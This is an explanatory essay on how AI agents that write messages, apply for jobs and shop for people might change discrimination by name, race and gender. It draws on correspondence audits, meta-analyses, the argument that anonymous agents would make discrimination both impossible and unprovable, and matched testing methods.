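# AI agents that write, apply and negotiate for people: what happens to discrimination by name, race and gender

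## Identity cues in messages and what correspondence experiments have found

AI agents are software systems that write, send or negotiate on a person's behalf. People use them to contact landlords, apply for jobs, ask officials for help and haggle over prices, sometimes approving every message and sometimes none. For decades, economists and sociologists have sent employers and landlords the same text under different names, and names common among white people have usually drawn more replies than names common among Black people. When software writes the message, and perhaps signs it, the recipient may learn less about the person behind it, learn just as much, or pick up a hint that the software added.

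An AI agent writes a message for a user (economists and lawyers say "principal") who wants a flat, a job or a good price. The recipient, who may be an employer, a landlord, a seller, an official or another AI system, reads the message and decides how to respond. An identity cue is anything in the message from which the recipient can infer the user's race, ethnicity, gender or a similar trait. Researchers have studied names most, but an email address, a school club, a pair of pronouns or a turn of phrase can also be a cue. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a paper on dialect bias in language models, cites 1999 work on speech in which listeners identified a speaker's race at better than chance from a single word.

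How many of these cues an agent controls depends on how much the user delegates. If the agent only drafts messages, it chooses the wording, and the user sends them under their own name. An agent that also sends messages chooses the recipients and timing, and often the address and signature, including the name. An agent that negotiates also answers questions and trades offers, and can reveal in a later message something it left out of the first. Researchers have audited bargaining too, but most of the evidence is about whether a first message gets a reply.

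### How a correspondence experiment works

A correspondence experiment is a type of audit study in which researchers send matched written messages that differ only in an identity cue, usually the name, and compare the responses. Earlier audit studies of hiring mostly sent a Black and a white actor of similar age, height and dress to apply in person for the same job. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, describe three problems with this method. Coaching cannot make two people identical in an employer's eyes. The actors know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally act in ways that affect the result. Hiring actors is also expensive, so these studies use only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can strongly influence the result.

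Their own experiment used paper, and later researchers have largely followed its plan. It ran in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, in these steps:

1. They took real résumés from job-search websites, stripped out names and contact details, and swapped schools and employers between the two cities so that no real job seeker would turn up in their own town. They sorted the results into a stronger and a weaker pool.
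2. They searched Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s for first names far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people misread.
3. They gave the fictitious applicants postal addresses and phone lines with voicemail.
4. For each newspaper advertisement they typically chose two stronger and two weaker résumés and drew lots. One of each got a name like Lakisha Washington, and the other two got names like Emily Walsh.
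5. They faxed out 4,870 résumés, half under each kind of name, and counted the callbacks for interviews.

Correspondence experiments provide evidence of discrimination because they assign names to résumés at random. In ordinary labour statistics, a racial gap might come from things about the applicants that the employer saw and the researcher did not. In these experiments, the same résumé goes out sometimes as Emily's and sometimes as Lakisha's. Over thousands of applications, the two groups are similar on average in experience, employment gaps and everything else an employer might care about, including features nobody recorded. Only the name differs systematically, so if callback rates differ by more than chance would produce, the name caused the difference.

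Let R(n, t) be the chance that a recipient gives a positive answer to text t sent under name n. The experiment estimates the response gap, which is R(white, t) − R(Black, t) in percentage points, averaged over the texts in the study. Many researchers instead report the ratio of the two rates, where 1 means equal treatment.

### What employers, landlords and scientists did

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, applicants with white names such as Emily got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and applicants with Black names such as Lakisha 6.45 percent. Because of this 3.2-point gap, applicants with Black names had to send about fifteen résumés for each callback, compared with about ten for those with white names. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by 0.4 points, so a white name helped as much as eight more years of experience. Most employers had no chance to show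 a preference, since 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Among the rest, employers who favoured white names outnumbered those who favoured Black names by more than two to one.

That study sampled job ads from the Sunday paper. Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied repeatedly to the same companies to find out which ones discriminated. They picked 108 of the largest US employers and aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties. They planned to send each vacancy eight applications, in pairs with one distinctively white and one distinctively Black name. They sent 83,643 applications in total. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the white-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones.

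The gap averaged 2.1 points but varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the study identified 23 companies as discriminating with high confidence. Gaps were much smaller at companies where callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, indicating that a central office handled recruiting.

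They found that male and female names did about equally well overall, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so a woman could still be at a disadvantage when applying to a particular company. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) pooled 37 US audit studies with 243,202 applications and also found no significant gender gap overall, but the gap differed clearly with the sex ratio of the occupation and the applicant's race.

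*Racial Discrimination and Housing Outcomes in the United States Rental Market* (Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins, 2021) reports the largest experiment on housing. In 2020 a software bot sent 25,428 inquiries to 8,476 property managers in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas. Each manager heard from three invented renters on three different days, in random order: one with a Black name (such as Shanice Thomas), one with a Hispanic name (Pedro Sanchez) and one with a white name (Caleb Peterson). *Discrimination During Eviction Moratoria* (Arefeva, Jowers and colleagues, 2024), which reuses the data, explains that the rental platform filled in the same sentence for everyone, "I am interested in this rental and would like to schedule a viewing," and that a reply counted if the manager confirmed within seven days that the flat was available.

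Inquiries under white names got such a reply 60 percent of the time, compared with 57.2 percent for Hispanic names and 54.4 percent for Black names, according to the real-estate news site Inman. In Chicago, the Black–white gap reached 20.2 points, according to *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets*, a summary of the study by the research network J-PAL. The researchers also looked up who eventually moved in, which correspondence experiments rarely do. Where a manager had ignored a Black or Hispanic inquirer, the chance that the next tenant was Black or Hispanic was 17.3 percent lower. This suggests that managers who ignore invented renters also turn away real ones, though it doesn't show that ignoring the email caused the outcome.

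Money and risk might seem to explain all this, since an employer or a landlord has something to lose. Scientists who get a polite request for a copy of their own article have next to nothing to lose. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, sent 18,000 such requests from fictional PhD students. They randomised whether the student had a German, Nigerian or Pakistani identity, how highly ranked the student's university was, and whether the paper was for a journal article or a class project. The German sender got a reply to 14.8 percent of the requests, the Nigerian sender to 11.4 percent and the Pakistani sender to 10.8 percent. Neither the university nor the purpose made a detectable difference. (In a companion experiment with 16,000 requests for datasets, the university did matter, and so did race.)

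In the email study, 88.9 percent of the scientists who replied granted access, at similar rates for every sender. Scientists discriminated by not replying, which takes no effort and which the sender cannot tell apart from a busy week. Recipients could also see the name in their inbox before opening the email, and they opened only 54.7 percent of the messages. An agent's wording cannot help a sender whose email a scientist skips because of the name. But the gap persisted among opened emails, so skipping does not explain all of it.

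| Experiment | Majority name | Minority name | Response gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, job applications | 9.65% (white) | 6.45% (Black) | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues, job applications | 25.1% (white) | 23.0% (Black) | 2.1 | 0.92 |
| Christensen and colleagues, rental inquiries | 60% (white) | 54.4% (Black) | 5.6 | 0.91 |
| Christensen and colleagues, rental inquiries | 60% (white) | 57.2% (Hispanic) | 2.8 | 0.95 |
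| Ibrahim and colleagues, requests for papers | 14.8% (German) | 11.4% (Nigerian) | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, requests for papers | 14.8% (German) | 10.8% (Pakistani) | 4.0 | 0.73 |

These studies rank differently depending on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The rental market has the largest gap in percentage points but one of the smallest as a ratio, because most inquiries get an answer. Where few messages succeed, a gap of three percentage points can cut someone's chances by a third.

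### How large the gap is across studies

The results of a single experiment depend on its year, city and choice of names, so researchers pool many experiments. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), which compares language models with human recruiters, takes its main human benchmark for hiring from Lippens and colleagues' meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments. The pooled ratio is 0.68 for Black applicants and 1.04 for women, so women did very slightly better than men. A separate analysis of 24 US field experiments found that white applicants received 36 percent more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants. Kline and colleagues found a much smaller gap, with a ratio of 0.92, and suggest that very large employers may discriminate less.

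The newest meta-analysis, *The State of Rental Discrimination* (Verhaeghe, Devos and colleagues, 2026), gathers 475 estimates from 114 field experiments on renting in 31 countries. Its main pooled ratio for ethnic and racial origin is 0.789, so minority applicants got about 21 percent fewer positive answers. It also reports signs of publication bias, which inflates the average because small studies tend to be published only when they find a large effect. To correct for this, the meta-analysis regresses the measured effects on their statistical imprecision and estimates what a perfectly precise study would show. The corrected ratio is 0.957, with a confidence interval from 0.886 to 1.033, which includes 1, the value for no discrimination.

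The evidence does not show that rental discrimination is an artefact of publication bias. According to the meta-analysis, the correction overshoots when true effects differ a lot between studies, as they do here, and another of its tests rejects the hypothesis of no underlying effect. For applicants with Arab, North African or Turkish names, the corrected ratio is still 0.771. For Black applicants, the correction raises the ratio from 0.821 to 0.987. The large US rental experiment found a ratio of 0.91 for Black names, which is between those two figures. The uncorrected average therefore probably overstates discrimination against Black renters in the United States, and the corrected average probably understates it. Discrimination can still be far worse in individual cities. A recent Toronto audit, cited in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found a Black–white gap of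 nearly twelve points.

*Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,928 effects from hiring and rental data. Racial and ethnic discrimination is about 15 percent stronger in hiring than in renting, or 7 percent after adjusting for publication bias. Discrimination by social origin, such as having a working-class job or none, is much stronger in renting.

### What a name tells the recipient

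Researchers choose names to signal race, but names can also suggest class, because parents of different incomes and schooling choose different ones. An employer who passes over Lakisha might be reacting to a guess about her class. Still, class seems to explain little of the racial gap in the American experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callback rates with mothers' education for each first name and found little relation. The rental researchers balanced their eighteen names by maternal education and saw no difference in replies by education level. Kline and colleagues used around 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, and could not detect any difference in success among Black women's first names.

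Immigration history is harder to separate from race, because a Nigerian or Pakistani name signals both. *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?*, which compares hiring experiments across nine countries, helps separate the two by comparing nonwhite natives with white immigrants. In the countries with the most discrimination, white natives got nearly twice as many callbacks as nonwhite applicants. Foreignness alone cannot explain that gap, because employers in every country discriminated significantly against nonwhite natives and only a little against white immigrants.

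*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) sets out the notion of discrimination that audit studies rely on, in which someone fares worse than others because of her race. To test for this, an experimenter must vary race and hold everything else constant. But there may be no sharp line between the traits that make up race as a social category and those that merely accompany it, which would make it unclear which traits to vary and which to hold constant. This problem matters less to a user deciding whether to let an agent leave out their name, because the omission removes whatever the recipient would have inferred from it, whether race, class or birthplace, including anything that would have counted in the user's favour.

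The names in these studies also signal race unusually clearly. Many Black Americans have names that don't suggest their race, and they presumably face less discrimination at the first email, when the name is the only cue.

### Dislike and guesswork

Economists distinguish two reasons for treating a name badly. Taste-based discrimination comes from dislike of a group: a landlord would rather not deal with its members, and will pay something to avoid it. Statistical discrimination comes from using group membership to guess something the recipient cannot see, such as whether the tenant will pay. Arefeva and colleagues put both into one equation for what a property manager expects to gain from letting to a tenant of a given group:

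u = π(R + βu) + (1 − π)βV − κ

Here R is the rent, π is the manager's belief about how likely such a tenant is to pay it, β is the discount factor, V is the value of having the flat empty again after an eviction, and κ is the manager's discomfort at having the tenant. Taste-based discrimination means κ is above zero for minority tenants even though π is the same for everyone. Statistical discrimination means κ is zero for everyone but π is lower for minority tenants. In both cases u falls and the manager does not answer the inquiry. A correspondence experiment on its own records the lack of a reply but cannot show whether κ or π was the reason.

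Arefeva and colleagues used the eviction bans of 2020 to test whether managers discriminate because they dislike minority tenants or because they use race or ethnicity to guess who will pay. When a manager cannot evict, a tenant who stops paying stays longer. If managers dislike minority tenants, this raises the penalty on them by an amount that does not depend on rent, so the gap should widen equally in cheap and expensive areas. If managers are guessing about payment, the extra penalty should grow with the value of the flat. Gaps did widen during the bans. The effect for Black renters was stronger in high-rent areas, which fits guessing, while the effect for Hispanic renters was fairly even across markets, which fits dislike.

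Huang and Bao (2023), in *Good Jobs, Good Tenants?*, ran a more direct test in London. They wrote to letting agents as White British, Indian, Nigerian, Chinese and Polish applicants, and told some agents the applicant's job. If agents use ethnicity to guess income, stating the job should shrink the ethnic gap in replies. Stating it raised replies for every group, but the gap stayed about the same. Huang and Bao conclude that the discrimination is mainly taste-based. This slightly overstates the result, since an agent who doubted the stated job, or who expected noise or overcrowding from minority tenants, would behave the same way.

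In hiring, the U.S. Civil Rights Act forbids treating applicants differently by race, whether the motive is dislike or a belief about productivity, as Kline and colleagues point out. The motive matters more for an AI agent because it determines which remedy could work. An agent can replace a guess about an applicant with the missing fact, but it can't talk a landlord out of disliking a group and can only keep the landlord from noticing that the applicant belongs to it.

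### The name and the text

In all these experiments the researchers cut the link between the name and the text. The rental study is the purest case, with one sentence for 25,428 inquiries. Outside experiments people write their own messages, and those differ: in length, in tone, in whether they mention a job, in how they ask. So the gap that people meet in life has two parts. Write t_W for the text that white users typically send and t_B for the text that Black users typically send. Then

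R(white, t_W) − R(Black, t_B) = [R(white, t_W) − R(Black, t_W)] + [R(Black, t_W) − R(Black, t_B)]

Correspondence experiments measure the effect of the sender's name and, by design, leave out the effect of the message's text. An agent that only drafts messages changes only the text, while an agent that also sends them can change both the text and the name.

The rental figures make a small example. Suppose that white renters' own messages do exactly as well as the platform's stock sentence and get replies 60 percent of the time. Suppose that Black renters' own messages do two points worse than the stock sentence would under the same names, so 52.4 percent instead of 54.4. (The two points are invented. The rental study has no data on how people write.) The gap in life is then 7.6 points, of which 5.6 are name effect and 2 are text effect. Now bring in an agent:

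- It drafts the same message for everyone, and users sign it. The text effect disappears and 5.6 points remain. This is no thought experiment, since the platform's auto-filled sentence already did it, and 5.6 points is what the researchers measured.
- It passes on each user's own wording without the name. The name effect disappears and 2 points remain, provided that nobody can guess the name from the wording.
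- It sends one uniform message with no name. Nothing is left for the recipient to go on, and the gap at first contact is zero.
- It drafts for everyone but writes better messages for white users. The name effect stays at 5.6 points and the text effect can grow past 2.

If leaving out names closes the gap, nameless inquiries might get the 60 percent response rate that white names get, the 54.4 percent that Black names get, or a lower rate still if managers distrust inquiries without a name. The rental experiment did not test nameless inquiries, so we can't tell from its results which would happen.

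The text effect can also narrow the gap. Black renters who expect a cold reception may write more careful messages than white renters do. If that care raises their reply rate by two points, to 56.4 percent, the actual gap is only 3.6 points. An agent that writes the same bland sentence for everyone would remove that benefit and widen the gap to 5.6 points.

The example so far treats the name and text effects as separate amounts that add up, but Bertrand and Mullainathan's data suggest that each can depend on the other. Their stronger résumés drew callbacks 10.79 percent of the time under white names and 6.70 percent under Black names. The weaker ones drew 8.50 and 6.19 percent. Suppose white applicants send the stronger résumés and Black applicants the weaker ones. The gap is then 4.60 percentage points. Measured on the stronger résumés, the name effect is 4.09 points, which leaves a text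 effect of 0.51 under Black names. Measured on the weaker résumés, the name effect is 2.31 points, which leaves a text effect of 2.29 under white names. Both splits are correct, but they give quite different impressions of how much of the gap an agent could close by writing better.

Agents that help everybody equally could widen the racial gap. In Boston and Chicago, moving every applicant from a weaker to a stronger résumé would have nearly doubled the gap in callbacks, from 2.31 to 4.09 percentage points, because employers rewarded the improvement under white names, while the gain for Black names was too small to distinguish from zero. Ranking the résumés by predicted callbacks instead shows a clear gain for Black applicants, from 5.37 to 8.60 percent, but white applicants gained about twice as much, from 7.18 to 13.60 percent. In London, however, stating a job helped every group by about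 the same amount. Much of what made the Boston and Chicago résumés stronger was also real qualifications, such as more experience and fewer gaps in employment. An honest agent can't add these, though it can present an applicant's existing record better.

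## The argument that anonymous agents end discrimination and also its proof

A property manager who cannot tell Shanice Thomas from Caleb Peterson cannot favour one over the other. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue more broadly in *Private Again* that AI agents could hide buyers so completely that sellers would be unable to discriminate. The same anonymity would leave anyone who still faced discrimination with no evidence to take to court.

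Wanting to hide one's identity is a normal reason to use a go-between. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues), an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, gives three reasons why people will want an agent: its time is cheaper, it is better at the task, or the user would rather not reveal who they are. The chapter mentions Disney, which bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously to keep prices from rising. Like Disney, a renter with a Nigerian name expects worse terms once the other side knows who is asking.

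### The argument, premise by premise

Mukherjee and Chang start with a reader who wants a book on a stigmatised topic. In an ordinary online purchase, the retailer can tie the search to an account, and the name, card and home address on the order all lead back to the reader. An agent could instead use an account of its own, pay with a single-use virtual card or cryptocurrency, and send the book to a parcel locker. The retailer would see a sale but could not connect it to the reader, or to anything else the reader had bought. The argument then runs like this:

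1. An agent can browse, pay, receive goods and review them without naming its user.
2. Discrimination in modern commerce is mostly statistical and algorithmic. Retailers vary prices by postcode, lenders score applicants on stand-ins for race and age, and advertisers target people by inferred traits. All of this takes data about an identifiable buyer.
3. A seller without such data cannot sort buyers into groups, so it has to treat them alike.
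4. Discrimination lawsuits need the same data, and a seller who deals only with anonymous agents never collects it.

If all of this holds, sellers cannot discriminate against people who use agents, and nobody could prove it if they did. Losing the proof matters only if some discrimination survives. It could survive if an agent reveals enough about its user for the seller to discriminate anyway, or if a seller applies one rule to everybody that happens to hurt one group, which a seller can do without knowing who anybody is.

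A well-known objection to the third premise is that deleting race from a model's data usually doesn't stop the model from discriminating, because it picks up on location, spending patterns and other traits that go along with race. Lawyers call this proxy discrimination. Mukherjee and Chang reply that a properly anonymous agent withholds the proxies too, so the model has nothing to discriminate on. They add in a footnote that this holds only if the agent is a "genuine shell". Device fingerprints, payment metadata, a shipping address or links between sessions might each defeat the anonymity. Most of the argument depends on this condition, which is hard to meet.

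### What a discrimination lawsuit needs

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim, which *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) defines for employment. Disparate treatment means treating people unequally because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that doesn't refer to the characteristic but clearly disadvantages a group, without a productive justification.

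Few defendants admit to disparate treatment, so a plaintiff often relies on a comparator, someone outside her group in a similar situation whom the defendant treated better. If she bought through an anonymous agent, she would have to give up her anonymity to sue, and the seller could truthfully answer that it never knew her race. Her comparator would be another agent that looked the same to the seller.

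To prove disparate impact, a plaintiff has to show with statistics how a practice affected her group compared with everyone else, which requires knowing which customers belong to the group. If every customer is an agent, the shop has no demographic records for a court to demand or an expert witness to analyse. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the claim would then fail even if the practice was unfair.

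They think most cases would fail earlier than this, at the complaint. In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state facts that make unlawful conduct plausible and not merely conceivable. A plaintiff has to meet this pleading standard before discovery, when she can demand the defendant's internal documents. She might otherwise meet it with direct evidence such as a biased email, a comparator (a similar person who was treated better), or statistics from journalists, regulators or earlier lawsuits. With anonymous agents, Mukherjee and Chang argue, she has none of these, so she can't get to discovery to find the facts her complaint needs.

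They extend the point to programmes meant to help, arguing that a public contract reserved for minority-owned businesses cannot work if the bidders are anonymous. This claim seems too strong, because an agent can identify its user to some recipients and not others. Shahidi and colleagues describe digital government identities that could reveal verified demographic details to a chosen party. A business owner could use one to prove eligibility to the contracting office without revealing those details to a supplier.

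### How anonymous a purchase can be

The first premise is true of what an agent could do, since lockers, disposable cards and temporary email addresses already exist. But the agents that companies are connecting to shops mostly work differently. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* sets out how merchants take orders through ChatGPT. ChatGPT can open a checkout session with just a list of items, but the merchant needs a delivery address, which includes a name, before it can complete an order for physical goods. The sample request in Stripe's documentation for agent purchases includes a full name, email address, phone number and street address.

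A merchant that receives all this knows as much as it would from an ordinary web order. It can quote for the items before it learns the buyer's name, so the name might come too late to affect the price. But under OpenAI's specification, the merchant sends back a new total each time the session changes, including when the address arrives. There are legitimate reasons for this, such as tax and postage, but the merchant could also raise the price for some postcodes. An agent could detect that by comparing the item prices before and after it supplied the address, though someone would have to build it to make that comparison.

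A shopper who wanted real anonymity would need a different setup and would have to maintain it. Using the same locker or account every week gives the retailer a history, even if it never learns a name. Some purchases also can't be anonymous. Mukherjee and Chang list credit among their examples of algorithmic discrimination, but the US banking rules they cite later require banks to verify who their customers are, so an agent can't get its user an anonymous mortgage.

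They also describe the agent as indistinguishable from any other user of the shop. This appears to be wrong for the agents people use today. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website that recorded the timing of requests, the technical details of each connection and what visitors did on the page. They sent it six agents, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as human visitors and ordinary web crawlers. A simple classifier told all of them apart with 100 percent accuracy. The Claude and Gemini agents had almost identical network traffic, but they moved the mouse and typed differently.

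This was a test site with a small set of visitors, and an agent built to imitate a person's browser might be harder to detect. The classifier also identified the make of the agent, not its user. A shop that detects Gemini learns very little about the person who sent it, but it learns enough to turn the agent away, which affects whether shops will accept anonymous agents at all.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) considers someone on the network who sees which sites an agent visits, and in what order, and tries to infer the user's gender, religion or politics. A shop sees only the visits to its own pages, so this risk comes from whoever carries the traffic. The company that runs the agent is better placed than either to infer these traits, since it has the user's instructions and often their account. Mukherjee and Chang's shell hides the user from the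 seller but not from this company.

### Sorting buyers without knowing who they are

Even if the shell works and the seller doesn't have the buyer's name, address or history, the seller may still be able to sort buyers by how they shop. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested this with a language model that bought headphones for six invented consumers, ranging from a graduate student on a very tight budget to an audiophile who barely looked at the price. They assigned each consumer a maximum price between $50 and $500 but gave the agent only a description of the consumer. Another model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and guessed the maximum.

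On average, its guess rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar the consumer was willing to pay. When Alavi and Nozari removed occupations, possessions, lifestyle details and talk of money from the conversations, the guess still rose by 93 cents, because it could be inferred from the agent's questions. For example, someone who asks whether better noise cancellation is worth another $40 is probably not an audiophile. When the agent was given only a dollar figure and told to keep it secret, the guess rose by just 21 cents per dollar.

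The result probably overstates what a shop could learn about real customers. The researchers wrote the six descriptions to suggest six price levels, and the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the guesser. A guesser that shares the buyer's stereotypes of a graduate student should easily recognize the buyer's portrayal of one. Still, the experiment undermines the inference that a seller who cannot identify buyers must treat them alike, because the seller can charge them different prices based only on how they bargain.

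Whether this hurts minority buyers is unclear. If a seller charges people what they seem willing to pay, and willingness to pay rises with income, then poorer groups would pay less. If the seller is instead detecting who has no time to compare offers, they could pay more. The seller has not used race in either case, so a disparate-treatment claim would rightly fail. A disparate-impact claim might be justified, and here Mukherjee and Chang's worry about missing data is a serious one. The same is true of simpler rules that can be applied even to perfect shells, such as refusing to deliver to certain neighbourhoods or turning down tenants who earn less than three times the rent.

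### When the name has to come out

An agent can keep a book buyer anonymous throughout a sale, but it can only delay identification in renting and hiring, the two markets with the most evidence of discrimination by name. A landlord will want to see who is coming to the viewing, run a credit check and put a name on the lease. An employer will interview the applicant and, in the United States, has to check a new hire's identity documents.

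How much the delay helps depends on why the recipient would have said no. In the US rental experiment, inquiries from Black names got 5.6 fewer replies per 100 than inquiries from white names. Suppose an agent leaves out the name and every inquiry then does as well as one from a white renter, which is a generous assumption because recipients may distrust a missing name. A Black renter would get 5.6 more replies per 100 inquiries. But if those managers dislike Black tenants, they may turn the renter down at the viewing. The response gap would be gone, but the renter would have made five or six pointless trips and been offered no more flats. This would count as a complete success in a correspondence experiment, which measures only the first reply.

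Late identification could do more than that. A manager can easily ignore an email, but turning away someone standing in the hallway with proof of income is awkward and takes an excuse. A manager who would otherwise have guessed that the renter might not pay can look at the pay slips. Some terms are also hard to take back. For example, a manager who has quoted a rent in writing will find it difficult to raise it after seeing the renter. So late identification should help most against guesswork and carelessness, and least against a landlord determined to avoid a group.

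Anonymity may also help with proof, which Mukherjee and Chang don't consider. A landlord might tell an anonymous agent on Tuesday that a flat is free, learn the renter's name on Wednesday, and say on Thursday that the flat has gone. If it is still on the market a week later, the renter has a dated record of the landlord's answers before and after he learned her name, so she can almost serve as her own comparator. The agent would have to reveal her name separately from everything else, because a landlord who learns her name and credit score in the same message can blame the credit score.

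An agent can also use the anonymous stage to get information for its user. Shahidi and colleagues describe a job seeker who wants to know about maternity leave but worries about what the employer would infer from the question. They propose that both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permissible question, with no penalty for asking. If every applicant's agent asks about maternity leave, the employer learns nothing about an applicant from the question. The job seeker can then find out which employers to avoid before any of them knows her age or gender.

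### The precedent of buying cars online

The closest thing to a field test of the argument is a study of American car sales from about twenty-five years ago. Car buyers normally haggle, and a salesperson who meets them in the showroom can guess from their appearance how much they know and how much they will pay. In the late 1990s, people began to use online buying services, which passed a shopper's request on to a dealer. *Consumer Information and Discrimination* (Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, 2003) used a large dataset of sale prices to compare what white and minority buyers paid with and without the internet.

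Offline, Black and Hispanic buyers paid about 2 percent more than other buyers. Differences in observable traits, such as income, education and the cost of shopping around, explained 65 percent of that premium, leaving about 0.7 percent unexplained, or $210 on a $30,000 car. Online, minority buyers paid nearly the same as white buyers, after controlling for income, education and neighbourhood.

*Consumer Information and Discrimination* gives two possible explanations for this and can't fully separate them. The internet removed cues to what a buyer would be willing to pay, which fits the idea that hiding a buyer protects them, but it also made information easier to find. A buyer who knows what the dealer paid for the car can hold out for a fair price even if the dealer can see who they are. A companion study by Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso, *How the Internet Lowers Prices*, matched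 a survey of buyers to sales records to find out why online prices were lower. Learning the dealer's invoice price and using the referral service both helped, and together they cut prices by 1.5 percent, or 22 percent of the dealer's average gross margin. Information about their car helped buyers who hated bargaining but not those who enjoyed it.

Buyers also weren't randomly assigned to use the internet, so the minority buyers who went online around 2000 may have been unusually good at finding a bargain in ways that income and education don't capture.

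Even so, the study is more encouraging for renters and job applicants than the story of the stigmatised book. Car buyers still had to reveal who they were to sign for the car and register it, so they only delayed the point at which the dealer could see them. If that was enough to remove most of the gap, full anonymity may not be necessary where the two sides settle the price early. Renting is harder because a landlord has to deal with the tenant for years and can still refuse after agreeing on the rent, while a dealer mostly wants to sell the car.

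### Testing without the seller's records

Mukherjee and Chang write that no defendant, regulator or third party could assemble demographic data on anonymous customers. This is true of existing customers, but correspondence experiments don't need the company's records, because the researchers choose the names themselves.

The same method works through agents and needs no data from the seller. A tester could give two copies of an agent the same shopping list and instructions, put a distinctively Black name in the delivery address of one and a white name in the other, and compare prices, delivery options and refusals. A third copy could use a locker and no real name. If all three get the same treatment over thousands of purchases, the shop isn't reacting to names. If the two named copies are treated differently, that is disparate treatment. To study disparate impact, the tester could recruit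 volunteers from different groups, let their agents shop normally and compare the totals.

Language models can behave differently each time they run, so the two agents might ask different questions and get different prices for that reason alone. Testers would have to script the messages or run many repetitions. Repetition is easy to automate, as the bot behind the US rental experiment showed by sending more than 25,000 inquiries. Agents also make it easier to continue the exchange after the first message.

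Showing that a market discriminates is easier than showing that a particular company does, but a lawsuit has to be against a particular company. Kline and Walters addressed this problem by treating a correspondence experiment as a collection of small experiments, one per job, and using the whole collection to judge each employer. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, for example, each job typically received two white-named and two Black-named applications. If an employer calls back both white-named applicants and neither Black-named one, that alone is weak evidence of discrimination, because an employer who ignores race and calls back two of the four would pick that pair one time in six.

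But other employers' behaviour also tells us something. Among jobs that made two callbacks, Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56 percent were not discriminating, and 34 percent called exactly the two white applicants. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this employer is innocent is at most

(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

So the employer is probably discriminating, but a 27 percent chance of innocence is too high to convict. Sending more applications to each job strengthens the evidence. Kline and Walters fitted a model to a later experiment with recent college graduates and estimated that about 17 percent of jobs discriminated by race, most of them severely. They then simulated a regulator who sends ten applications to each job and investigates only if the probability of discrimination exceeds 80 percent. The regulator would catch between 7 and 10 percent of the discriminators and falsely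 accuse fewer than 0.2 percent of the others.

In a sample of 1,000 jobs, employers would discriminate in 170. The regulator would correctly flag 12 to 17 of these and wrongly flag one or two of the other 830. This would not help most victims, but it might worry employers. The regulator could catch more discrimination by sending more applications or accepting more false alarms. The later experiment on large US employers sent up to a thousand applications per company and was able to single out 23 companies.

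A plaintiff might be able to use such results, since Mukherjee and Chang list organised scrutiny among the sources of statistical evidence for a complaint, and matched testing is a form of it. In the housing case *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court even allowed a Black tester herself to sue after an agent falsely told her that no flats were available, although she had never intended to rent one. But a test can't show that a seller had discriminated against a particular anonymous customer, because that requires a record of who the customer was.

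Mukherjee and Chang suggest that companies that provide agents could store an audit trail and release it only on a court's order. They have fraud and money laundering in mind, but the same trail could supply the demographic baseline that a disparate-impact claim lacks, if users agreed to tell the provider which group they belong to. The provider, the only party that already knows who everybody is, would then also hold a large store of sensitive data.

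These options weaken the claim that anonymity makes discrimination impossible to prove. If an agent reveals nothing about its user's identity, the seller cannot commit disparate treatment, so there is none to prove. If it reveals clues, testers can vary them and measure their effect. The serious difficulty is proving disparate impact, because a regulator can no longer just ask a company for its customer data and has to find volunteers or go to the agents' providers.

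### Who gets an agent, and who will deal with one

Even an agent that hides its user's identity perfectly protects only the people who have one. Mukherjee and Chang expect the first users of anonymous agents to be wealthy and technically fluent. They expect sellers to continue discriminating against everyone else, so that discrimination becomes concentrated on people whose identities are still visible.

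Discrimination can become concentrated on visible customers without leaving them worse off than before. Suppose a dealer charges visible Black customers 2 percent more than white customers and anonymous agents. If one Black customer in five uses an agent, the average premium for Black customers falls from 2 to 1.6 percent, while the other four still pay the same 2 percent premium. They would be worse off if sellers tried to recover lost profits from the customers they can still identify, or put less effort into treating them fairly because fewer influential people complain. Both are plausible, but Mukherjee and Chang have no data on either.

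Their remedy is to treat agents as civil rights infrastructure, like legal aid or free internet access in public libraries. The state could provide or subsidise them, or require large platforms to offer them free. The last option fits badly with the rest of the argument. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends out for use on its own premises. A shopping platform that supplies the agent knows whose agent it is, and may steer the user towards whatever the platform wants to sell. Free access to such an agent gives nobody anonymity from the platform. (Whether cheaper agents also bargain worse is a separate problem of access.)

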